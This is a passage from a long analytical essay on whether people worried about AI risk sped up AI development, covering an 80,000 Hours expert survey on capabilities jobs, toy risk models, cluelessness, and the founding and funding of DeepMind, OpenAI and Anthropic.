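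Imagining the world without the movement is a reasonable way to judge whether it did more good than harm. Tom's comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a job, because that person can't undo the movement but may be able to work on safety somewhere else. His comparison depends on whether a movement that avoided capabilities work could have raised enough money and found an audience. The funding trouble of Kulveit's group in Prague gives some reason to doubt this. Jaan Tallinn now invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on safety, so some of the field's money comes from the AI industry. But he was already donating from his Skype fortune in the movement's early years.

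## The view that the record does not settle the sign

Ngo does not claim to know that the people he criticises did more harm than good, and Marks claims only that nobody has shown they did. Some people in the field go further and think that the good and bad effects of this kind of work are similar in size, and that nobody should therefore be confident about whether the net effect is good or bad.

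### What 11 experts told 80,000 Hours

Much of the published advice on this question comes from a survey that Benjamin Hilton wrote up for 80,000 Hours in 2023. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It picked the people it thought best informed, knowing that they disagreed. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously.

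Four of the 11 advise against such jobs in most circumstances. Experts 3 and 5, who expect AGI to be catastrophic unless something changes, make exceptions mainly for secretive work. Expert 7, in a single sentence, allows for capabilities research with a big payoff of some other kind but recommends scepticism by default. Expert 9 thinks alignment is so far behind capabilities that a talented person who chooses to work on it helps both by speeding up alignment and by slowing down capabilities.

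Another four are open to the jobs. Expert 2 expects a complete solution to include research that is closely tied to capabilities, and thinks worried people should do some of it. Expert 10 agrees that speeding up AI is bad, all else equal, but thinks one engineer adds so little that better safety research and useful experience can easily make up for it. Expert 8 thinks much the same. Expert 11 cares most about whether the first few labs to build very powerful AI will trust each other enough to agree on rules, and would accept capabilities work from someone who improves relations between those labs. Expert 11 thinks people who can't tell whether they are doing that should probably stay out of capabilities research.

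Experts 1, 4 and 6 are in between. Expert 1 wishes the labs would slow down, but would still tell most people early in their careers to take a technical job at one if it suits them, because they would probably learn more of value than they would contribute to capabilities. Expert 1 is much less keen on senior jobs raising money for a lab or creating excitement about its results.

Experts 8 and 9 disagree partly about how much one person matters. Expert 8 notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. Expert 9 replies, in effect, that this average is misleading because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. Expert 9 has the better argument for frontier labs, which hire from the top of the field and pay accordingly. Expert 8 also says the calculation doesn't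 apply to labs or large funders, so it can't excuse the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

The four-to-four split says little about what most experts believe, because 80,000 Hours chose people for their variety of views and half of them didn't answer. It is also a disagreement between people who are often quite confident, which is different from everyone being unsure. Expert 4 is the one who says outright that the considerations on each side are of comparable size, and names six:

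- More people who care about the risk gain skills that they can later use to reduce it (good).
- If AGI comes sooner, there is less time for work on alignment and governance (bad).
- If it comes sooner, fewer organisations will be building it in the critical period (good).
- More people who care about the risk are inside the labs, where they can build support for dealing with it (good).
- If AGI comes sooner, those people have less time to rise to positions of influence (bad).
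- International politics also has less time to change (unclear).

Expert 4 doesn't say how large any of these effects is, so "comparable" is a personal judgement. Despite this uncertainty, Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities job to learn skills if the person stays friends with people who worry about AI risk and keeps reading about it, and opposes taking the job otherwise. The condition is meant to guard against *value drift*, a gradual change in a person's goals or beliefs under the influence of their surroundings.

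Expert 6 thinks that "capabilities work brings AGI closer, which is bad" is probably right on average but too crude to be very useful, and would ask six questions about a particular piece of work. Does it remove an obstacle to AGI, for example by making large models cheaper to train? Will it encourage others to invest more? Will spending more now leave less room for a sudden jump later? Does it make models more dangerous, or only more useful? Does it make new alignment research possible? Who will see or use the results?

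Two projects that both count as capabilities work can differ a lot in how much risk they add. Expert 6 regards a model's understanding of the world as a main source of the danger. Training an existing language model to follow instructions makes it more useful without improving that understanding much. A more efficient way to train large models does improve it, and anyone who reads about the method can copy it. Expert 6 considers published work of this second sort probably harmful, "but not obviously so", and would avoid it unless it clearly helps alignment or the researchers take careful precautions. Students needn't worry much, because very few student projects matter.

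### A sign that differs from job to job

People who call the sign uncertain can mean that it differs between jobs, that a given job has a definite sign nobody knows, or that the consequences are too complex to justify any estimate. Expert 6 mostly means the first, as does 80,000 Hours, whose overall verdict on working at a leading lab is "it's complicated".

In the first version of its career review, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours judged that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful", but that many individual jobs that did so, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. The August 2024 revision, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, is more cautious. In it, 80,000 Hours says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, recruitment and operations, probably speed up progress towards the systems it fears, and recommends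 avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It still thinks that some jobs in alignment, information security and writing safety policies are among the best available to anyone, even at a company that is making things worse overall.

If this is right, some jobs at a lab may do good while others make little difference or do harm, and the record of the labs as a whole can't show which are which. We may still learn a good deal from it about founders and the leaders of large projects, because it mostly reflects their effects.

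A job's effects also include what it enables the person to do later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people already at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. An applicant can't know whether a job will lead to something like that, so even a detailed job description doesn't fully settle whether the job's net effect will be good or bad.

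### A sign that is fixed but unknown

A particular job may also have a definite effect on risk that nobody can work out. A simple model shows how easily this happens:

change in risk = (months of acceleration caused × added risk per month) − risk removed by the person's safety work

Here "risk" is the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points, and a positive result means the person increased the risk. Both terms in the subtraction should count only changes in risk that would not have happened without that person.

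All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a researcher brings AGI forward by half a month, each month of acceleration adds 0.10 percentage points of risk, and the researcher's safety work removes 0.04 points. The acceleration adds 0.05 points, so the researcher causes a net increase in risk of 0.01 points. The table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Months of acceleration | Added risk per month | Risk removed | Change in risk |
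|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.01 |
| Less acceleration | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Acceleration less dangerous | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Better safety work | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Acceleration harmless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Acceleration slightly helpful | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Speeding up AGI by six fewer days is enough to turn a harmful career into a helpful one. Nobody can measure how much one person changes AGI's arrival date to within six days, or come close to measuring the other two quantities accurately enough.

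Half a month is also a large acceleration to attribute to one person. A commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guesses that raising total investment in AI by 2 to 5% would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks. An ordinary engineer's contribution must be far smaller. But if the acceleration and the safety work are both a hundred times smaller, the sign of the net effect stays the same. So Expert 10's point that one engineer adds little to capabilities is reassuring only if that engineer adds more than a little to safety.

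The added risk per month is the hardest number to estimate. Four of Expert 4's six considerations affect it, some raising it and others lowering it. If arriving earlier doesn't make AGI more dangerous, the first term is zero and only the safety work counts. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay would give people more time to work on alignment but would also prolong their exposure to other dangers that a superintelligent AI might remove.

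The number may not be constant, either. *A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model much like Expert 3's example, in which some alignment research takes about 25 years however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, no matter how much other research gets done in exchange, but if it is 40 years away, the same two years do no harm. The damage from a month of acceleration could therefore be zero or enormous, depending on when AGI would otherwise arrive, which nobody knows.

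The safety term can also be negative. Expert 8, one of the more optimistic respondents, warns that a real gain in safety can increase the danger if it hides signs of a later problem or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. So a career with no effect on the arrival of AGI could still do net harm.

A person can still estimate the *expected* effect. If the researcher in the starting case thinks it equally likely that each month of acceleration adds 0.20 points of risk or none, the career either adds 0.06 points or removes 0.04, for an average increase of 0.01. If the researcher comes to think the harmless case is twice as likely as the other, the career slightly reduces risk on average. The estimate is therefore fragile, though better evidence about acceleration would make it firmer.

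### Cluelessness

The most radical version of the view is that no such average is justified. Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*, and Hilary Greaves gives the standard statement of it in *Cluelessness* (2016). She begins with a case she considers harmless. Helping an old lady across the road will slightly delay other people, change which children they conceive, and so perhaps lead to a dictator in the next century. But not helping her could also lead to one, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in the expected value, and it makes sense to help her.

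Greaves thinks some choices are different, and calls them cases of complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one option would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, there are also reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is giving money for mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Greaves denies that a person who can't weigh these arguments should treat the two conclusions as equally likely, as they would the two sides of a coin.

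A job at a frontier lab seems to meet her conditions. Expert 4 lists quite different kinds of reasons on both sides, and there is no agreed way to compare, say, fewer competitors with less time for diplomacy. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* applies the idea to such careers and cites Open Philanthropy's decision to give OpenAI millions of dollars, which may have increased the risk that the funder wanted to reduce. That result was hard to predict, but this doesn't show that a careful funder could have made no estimate at all.

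Greaves considers whether a clueless person should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. Some estimates in the set would favour taking the job and others would favour refusing it. Under a liberal rule for choosing, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on *every* estimate, so the person may either take the job or refuse it. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on *any* estimate, so the person may do neither, and the rule gives no guidance on how to answer a job offer. Greaves also admits that sceptics of this approach may be right that a rational person should act on a single estimate.

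Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that impartial concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one action to another, because people understand the total consequences of their actions too coarsely and are unaware of too many possibilities. In work on AI safety, he finds that the same project is good on some reasonable estimates and bad on others, and that any way of weighing those estimates is arbitrary. He lists Ngo among his critics for objecting that people face the same difficulties in simple everyday decisions without being clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that filling in the missing details differently doesn't usually change everyday decisions, but does change judgements about the whole future.

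DiGiovanni asks about all consequences, everywhere and for all time, while a recruit may only want to know whether a job makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely. The narrower question is hard, but some evidence bears on it, and a person can be clueless about the value of the distant future without being clueless about how a job affects the risk of catastrophe. Even on DiGiovanni's view, people can act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, so a recruit who accepted his argument could still refuse to mislead the public on an employer's behalf.

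### Whether the uncertainty is too convenient

The conclusion that the record is unclear is convenient for someone who already wants the job. The work is interesting, well paid and prestigious, and an applicant may feel free to accept if nobody can show that it does harm. Ngo's complaint that people can nearly always find a scenario in which their project helps also applies here.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a reason to expect this bias across the field. Conjecture argues that investors, journals and the press all reward advances in capabilities much more than advances in alignment, so people will find arguments for capabilities work faster than they find the flaws in them. Any group can also act without asking the others, so the group most optimistic about its own effect is the most likely to act. Conjecture concludes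 that the case for speeding up AI should be overwhelming, not just plausible, as people would demand of someone who claimed that stealing was necessary.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this. It is wary of arguments for doing some harm now to do more good later, because people can use them to justify unethical behaviour, and it generally recommends looking for another way to gain the same experience. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would take the job, since a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. But it thinks forbidding everything that might cause harm would be too dogmatic, because most actions carry some risk of harm. In the 2023 version of its advice, it added that many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. Someone who refuses every doubtful job on principle may leave useful safety work undone.

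The reply works for jobs whose main purpose is to reduce risk, because they have a definite benefit to weigh against the acceleration. It is much weaker for jobs that mainly make models more capable, where the harm is fairly direct and the benefit depends on what the person does years later. Uncertainty about the sign also gives no more reason to accept an offer than to decline it. An applicant who cites it could ask whether they would find the same argument convincing if the job were dull and paid half as much.

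## Would DeepMind and OpenAI have been built without them?

The foundings of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 are good tests of *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. "Somebody else would have done it" is a decent excuse for an engineer at a large lab, because the lab can usually replace them. It ought to be a much weaker excuse for the founders and first investors of a company in a field that hardly anyone takes seriously.

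### DeepMind's early backers

Shane Legg had the clearest record of concern about AI risk among DeepMind's three founders. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought that abstract work on safety would stay shaky until researchers understood AGI more concretely. That view can be a reason to start building AGI, although a reader objected at the time that understanding a design is not the same as building it.

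Demis Hassabis was a less typical case. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, describes him as someone who saw himself as a pure scientist and never belonged to the crowd around the Singularity Institute. But he shared that crowd's assumption that a single careful project had the best chance of producing safe AI. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, later pressed Google harder than the other two did for an ethics and safety board.

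Legg and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped introduce them, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Thiel was already giving money to the institute, so concern about AI helps explain how the three men met, but it explains less well why he invested. In Mallaby's account, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

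Jaan Tallinn's motive is much clearer. He told Semafor that he had been sceptical about the danger until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant in March 2009 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post from a physics conference in Copenhagen, records him telling the audience that machines cleverer than people were coming soon and might wipe everyone out. He joined DeepMind's board, but he has since pointed out that his fund did not invest in the first round. It invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, so that stake would have been worth roughly $6.5 million. Elon Musk also invested, and may have helped bring about the sale by boasting of his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

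Money for AGI was hard to find in 2010, but by early 2014 Musk, Google and Facebook were all trying to buy DeepMind, even though it had "not done anything of note at this point", in the words of The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Facebook offered more than Google. If Thiel had said no in 2010 and nobody had taken his place, Hassabis and Legg might have had to wait two to four years to find investors. That guess covers only the delay to DeepMind. Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, would have kept developing neural networks in the meantime.

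Legg's own forecasts give a hint that the delay to AI as a whole might have been smaller. On the last day of 2011 he announced that he was once again leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the likeliest year and 2028 as the average. Starting DeepMind had apparently not led him to expect AGI any sooner. (He may, of course, have been counting on something like DeepMind all along.)

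During those years, no well-funded company would have been openly trying to build AGI. Hassabis turned down Mark Zuckerberg's higher offer because Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Facebook was ready to spend heavily on AI researchers, but Zuckerberg was not yet the sort of person who would have founded DeepMind.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

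OpenAI's founders, by contrast, had powerful competitors by 2015. On 25 May that year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence that came out through Musk's lawsuit against the company. A month later Altman proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

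Altman made a replaceability argument at the start. He assumed that AI would arrive whatever he did, and that he could change only who built it. He didn't ask, at least in these early messages, whether a second lab would make it arrive sooner.

Musk testified in April 2026 that his fears came from a 2015 meeting at which Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said (Fortune, 2026). He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His emails from the time are consistent with this testimony, and they are stronger evidence because he wrote them before the lawsuit. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very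 bad news.

Musk's fear of AI is hard to separate from his wish to be in charge of it. He tried to buy DeepMind in 2014. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he later wanted control of OpenAI's planned for-profit company, and that Altman testified the other founders believed no single person should control AGI. Musk argued on the stand that people could be safe only if AI stayed out of the hands of anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

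Musk and OpenAI's lawyers disagreed about whether the company needed him. Musk testified that he had thought of the idea and the name, recruited the key people, including the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google, and provided all of the initial funding (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives the fullest version). William Savitt, for OpenAI, answered that the other founders did the work. KEYT reported him as saying that Musk only dropped in now and then with advice and sometimes shouted at staff for being too slow. The jury didn't have to choose between these accounts because it found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Each side had an obvious interest in its own version, but Musk can't claim that OpenAI would not exist without him and also say that someone else would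 have started it.

In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that announcing $100 million in funding for OpenAI would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested saying $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He gave $38 million, less than 4% of $1 billion. The pledge probably helped OpenAI's credibility more than its finances.

Credibility mattered because OpenAI was competing for a small number of researchers. Brockman's notes from February 2016 put the founding team's salary at $275,000 plus a share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the team, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Google and Facebook were willing to pay so much for people who could advance AI that Zaremba and his colleagues would very likely have worked on it elsewhere without OpenAI. But an ordinary start-up could not easily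 have hired them for a fraction of what they could earn at those companies. Altman wrote on the day of the launch that DeepMind's counteroffers "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". The founders' stated concern for humanity gave OpenAI a recruiting advantage that a purely commercial replacement would have lacked.

Musk came to think the effort was futile. In a 2018 email quoted by DLN News (2026), he told the other founders that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He left the board that year, and OpenAI raised the billions elsewhere. His money was therefore replaceable by 2018, though it may not have been in 2015.

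### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the message, reads it as a retort to Yudkowsky's public criticism of Altman and his peers two months earlier.

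Altman is a good witness on why he started OpenAI, even if he was also teasing a critic. He had no firsthand knowledge of DeepMind's first funding, though other accounts agree that Yudkowsky helped with it. Altman's superlative is harder to defend. Yudkowsky was not the only person giving warnings, and both Altman and Musk had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by 2015, so they might well have become interested in AGI without him. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". If he and Altman are both right, his warnings contributed to an outcome he considers disastrous.

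### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) made the most deliberate outside attempt to influence OpenAI by announcing a grant of $30 million, spread evenly over three years. This was not much less than Musk gave in total. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

Open Philanthropy said openly that it was mainly paying for the partnership with OpenAI. It thought frontier labs would be essential for doing safety research and making the subject respectable, and that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this role best. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared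 a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Those ties would have made it hard for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially, even though it disclosed them.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has put the probability that OpenAI needed the money to start up at "effectively 0%". This is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. Whether the grant sped OpenAI up is more debatable, and Moskovitz thinks it did not. He believes that without it, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors would have given more. He even hopes that the grant slowed things down a little.

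A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered him by comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where 1% of the balls are breakthroughs. Thirty extra draws would give about a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, which would attract the next, much larger investor. The critic conceded that the effect would be small if OpenAI could easily have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz, who had watched from another AI lab's boardroom as it raised several rounds, was sure that OpenAI could have. He remembered Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

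If that is right, OpenAI must have gained something other than money by giving up a board seat. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), published within weeks of the announcement, suggested that it gained recognition as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Moskovitz's defence makes this reading more plausible, because the less OpenAI needed the cash, the more of the grant's effect must have come from the endorsement, which other investors could not have supplied. Any benefit from Karnofsky's presence on the board has to be weighed against this. Moskovitz, who was unsure how much he could legally share, says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and urged the other leaders to spend time on them.

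### Whether only OpenAI could have started the race

Karen Hao makes the strongest case against replaceability. In *Empire of AI* (2025), quoted in *What just happened?*, she writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable". She points to its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's gift for raising money, and concludes that the enormous cost of its models and the race to build them could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo objects by pointing to the falling cost of computing.

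A little arithmetic shows what his objection can and can't do. Suppose that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every *h* years, and that OpenAI was willing to spend *r* times as much on one model as the next most daring lab. That lab can afford the same model after

delay = *h* × log₂(*r*)

years. With invented figures of *h* = 2 and *r* = 4, the delay is four years. If better algorithms also make training cheaper, so that the cost halves every year, the delay falls to two. Even a lab willing to spend sixteen times as much as anyone else gets only four years ahead at that rate. Falling costs turn Hao's "never" into "later", but the delay may still be long enough to matter.

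The formula also assumes that somebody builds the model as soon as they can afford it. DeepMind, which had Google's backing and was the best-funded AGI lab in the world, underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Cheap computing alone therefore might not have produced a large language model when the formula predicts. On the other hand, a rival that sees a reason to spend more doesn't have to wait for prices to fall.

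Hao's argument is stronger about the race than about the technology. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers together in one team, a kind of Manhattan Project for safety. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and then helped to start a competitor, OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a betrayal. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) leans towards the view that a race would have happened anyway. The LessWrong reviewer doubts this, because Mallaby's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to competition from China, and because treaties on nuclear weapons show that hostile countries can cooperate.

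The reviewer is partly right about China, but Hassabis's plan was fragile even without OpenAI, because it required Facebook, and every wealthy person who read the same warnings, to leave the field to a company that Google owned. Some kind of race would probably have happened anyway, but a race that began in 2015 between two labs that both aimed at AGI seems to depend much more on the particular people involved.

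Nobody has carefully estimated how much time this amounts to. One commenter guessed two to four years at most for the whole community. That is compatible with Moskovitz's figure of roughly zero, which covers only a single grant.

### When everyone has a replacement

Replaceability arguments can mislead because people who are each replaceable can still have a large effect together. Suppose three founders could each start an AGI lab. AGI arrives in 2030 if at least one of them does, and in 2036 if none does. Each founder expects the other two to go ahead, concludes that staying out would change nothing, and starts a lab. Each is right that their own choice made no difference, but together they have brought AGI forward by six years.

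Allowing for uncertainty about the others doesn't help much. If a founder thinks that each of the other two has an independent 90% chance of going ahead, the chance that both stay out is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The founder's expected effect is therefore 1% of six years, or about three weeks. The three founders' estimates add up to nine weeks, although the true total is still six years. Each estimate is reassuringly small only because the founder is so confident that the others will go ahead. If each founder put that chance at 50%, each estimate would be a year and a half.

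The Shapley value, a standard method in economics for dividing credit for a joint result, averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Whoever comes first brings AGI forward by six years, and the others add nothing. Each of the three founders comes first in a third of the orderings, so each is credited with two years. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility afterwards, but it doesn't tell a founder what to do, because if the other two are committed, staying out won't delay AGI. The founder would also have to change the other two's minds, by making an agreement with them or by refusing publicly enough that they reconsider.

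Unlike the companies in the example, DeepMind and OpenAI did not start independently, and this counts against the early founders. DeepMind's sale to Google was a large part of what frightened Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Altman wanted a lab outside Google. Some of OpenAI's staff later started Anthropic. Someone asking in 2010 whether others would build AGI anyway can't count a rival that will exist only because of their own company. If the second founder in the example acts in response to the first, and the third in response to the second, then the first founder's decision accounts for the full six years and the third's for none.

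That account is too simple. Musk would have had Google Brain to worry about even if DeepMind had never existed, and his quarrel with Page was about Page's attitude to machines in general. Still, "someone else will do it" was probably a better argument for founding OpenAI in 2015 than for founding DeepMind in 2010, partly because people had already acted on it.

The example also treats the three labs as interchangeable, but real competitors can push each other to go faster, so a third lab might bring AGI closer even when two already exist. Its founder could reply that it will be the most careful of the three. Some people think that founders worried about AI risk improved the field in this way. One LessWrong commenter thought that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was much better than what he had expected ten years earlier, when he thought AGI would come from finance or a company with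 no interest in the danger. That claim is about who builds AI, and it can be true even if the same founders also made AI arrive sooner.

### Tallinn's policy

Tallinn told Semafor that he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups to "displace money that doesn't care". By 2023 he thought the plan had failed, because labs he had funded were privately worried about AI but would not support a public call to pause.

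His current policy, which he describes on LessWrong as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", has a different rationale. He thinks keeping his money out would slow AI much less than his critics suppose. Prominent founders have no trouble raising funds, and in most of the alternatives he can imagine, Anthropic takes venture capital from the beginning. His donations also grow with his wealth, and the investment acts as a hedge, because his shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs the money.

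The insurance argument is good as long as his money is replaceable. It very likely was in 2021, when he backed Anthropic. This is less clear for DeepMind, which found it increasingly difficult to pay for its research before Google bought it, although a holder of 1% can't have been decisive very often. The old rationale also conflicts somewhat with the new one. An investor who takes the place of one indifferent to safety gains a little influence over the company, but the displaced money may go to the next AI company instead.

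Tallinn accepts that *functional decision theory* supports a fair criticism of his policy. Under this theory, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. An investor who assumes the founders will find the money anyway should therefore consider what would happen if every investor who made that assumption declined, since the founders might then not find it. Tallinn conceded this in reference to Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

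Dai, whose own work helped to inspire this family of theories, declined to be used as an example of it. He said that he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and his best guess is that there is almost no logical correlation between different people's choices, because people differ too much in things such as their attitudes to risk and ethical intuitions. He had refused instead because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he believed increased the risk, or have a financial interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

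Tallinn, who invested, finds the exotic objection fair, but Dai, who refused, doesn't rely on it. Dai's reasons are more useful to anyone else deciding whether to invest, because they hold even if the company would have raised all the money anyway. When someone known for worrying about AI risk invests, other people take it as a sign that the company is acceptable, even if a venture capitalist would otherwise have bought the same shares. This signalling gave Tallinn pause too, and he discussed the decision with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

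### Evidence that would narrow the range

For DeepMind, the most useful evidence would be a list of the investors Hassabis and Legg approached in 2010 and 2011, with their answers. If the founders turned down another offer in favour of Thiel's, that would show they could have raised money without him. Repeated refusals would suggest that the company survived because of the contacts they made through the Singularity Institute.

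The emails and testimony of OpenAI's founders show a good deal about their motives but almost nothing about what rivals would have done without OpenAI. Evidence of that would have to come from research proposals and computing budgets at Google and Facebook from about 2015 to 2020, and above all from any plan for a very large language model that managers rejected or postponed. If Google had such a plan a few months behind OpenAI's, Hao is wrong, but if its managers dismissed the idea until OpenAI had shown that it worked, she is closer to the truth than Ngo allows. Other labs later caught up quickly, but that doesn't show whether they would have built such models without OpenAI, because they had its published results to copy.

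Estimating the joint effect requires a different kind of evidence, about how far each founder and investor was responding to the others. Some already exists in emails. Altman named Google as the reason to act in May 2015, and Musk named DeepMind the following February. A similar record from people who considered starting or funding an AGI lab and decided against it would be just as valuable, since it would show whether a refusal ever persuaded anyone else to stay out.

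## Did scaling language models for safety's sake make things worse?

OpenAI and DeepMind both set out to build AGI, but neither began with language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Scaling a language model means training a larger network on more text with more computing power. Two researchers who worked on safety, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, did much to turn first OpenAI and then DeepMind towards scaling language models. They and their colleagues argued that safety research needed stronger models, that language models were a less dangerous route to AGI than the alternatives, and that faster progress early on would mean slower progress later, when the pace mattered more.

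### How OpenAI came to build GPT-3

OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on it, and Amodei then pushed to make it bigger, according to *What just happened?*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Ngo puts the hardware at 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

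Amodei justified this largely as a help to alignment research, Ngo writes, and also seems to have wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. But he believed in scale before he worked on safety. At the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in late 2014, he and his colleagues found that speech recognition kept improving as they added data, computing power and parameters. He told Big Technology that these "very smooth trends" had a big effect on him. His interest in safety grew later, at Google. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that the group who later left OpenAI with him had believed that models would keep getting better, almost without end, with more computing power, but that this would not give them the right values.

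It is natural both to expect scaling to work and to worry about safety. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, remembers that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work. Clark says that anyone who assumes this is bound to worry about safety. Someone who expects scaling to work also has a good idea of how to build AGI. In 2019 Jan Leike gave a talk at DeepMind arguing, on similar grounds, that AGI was about six years away, and Ngo recalls that hardly anyone there agreed except Shane Legg. Leike's date was too early, but Ngo thinks he was right that progress would be much faster than most people expected.

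This makes Amodei's counterfactual effect hard to judge. He might have pressed for larger models even if he had never thought about safety, and he could have done so at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI. But Big Technology describes his ten months at Google as a struggle with a large, slow company, and it is hard to imagine Google giving him half its computers.

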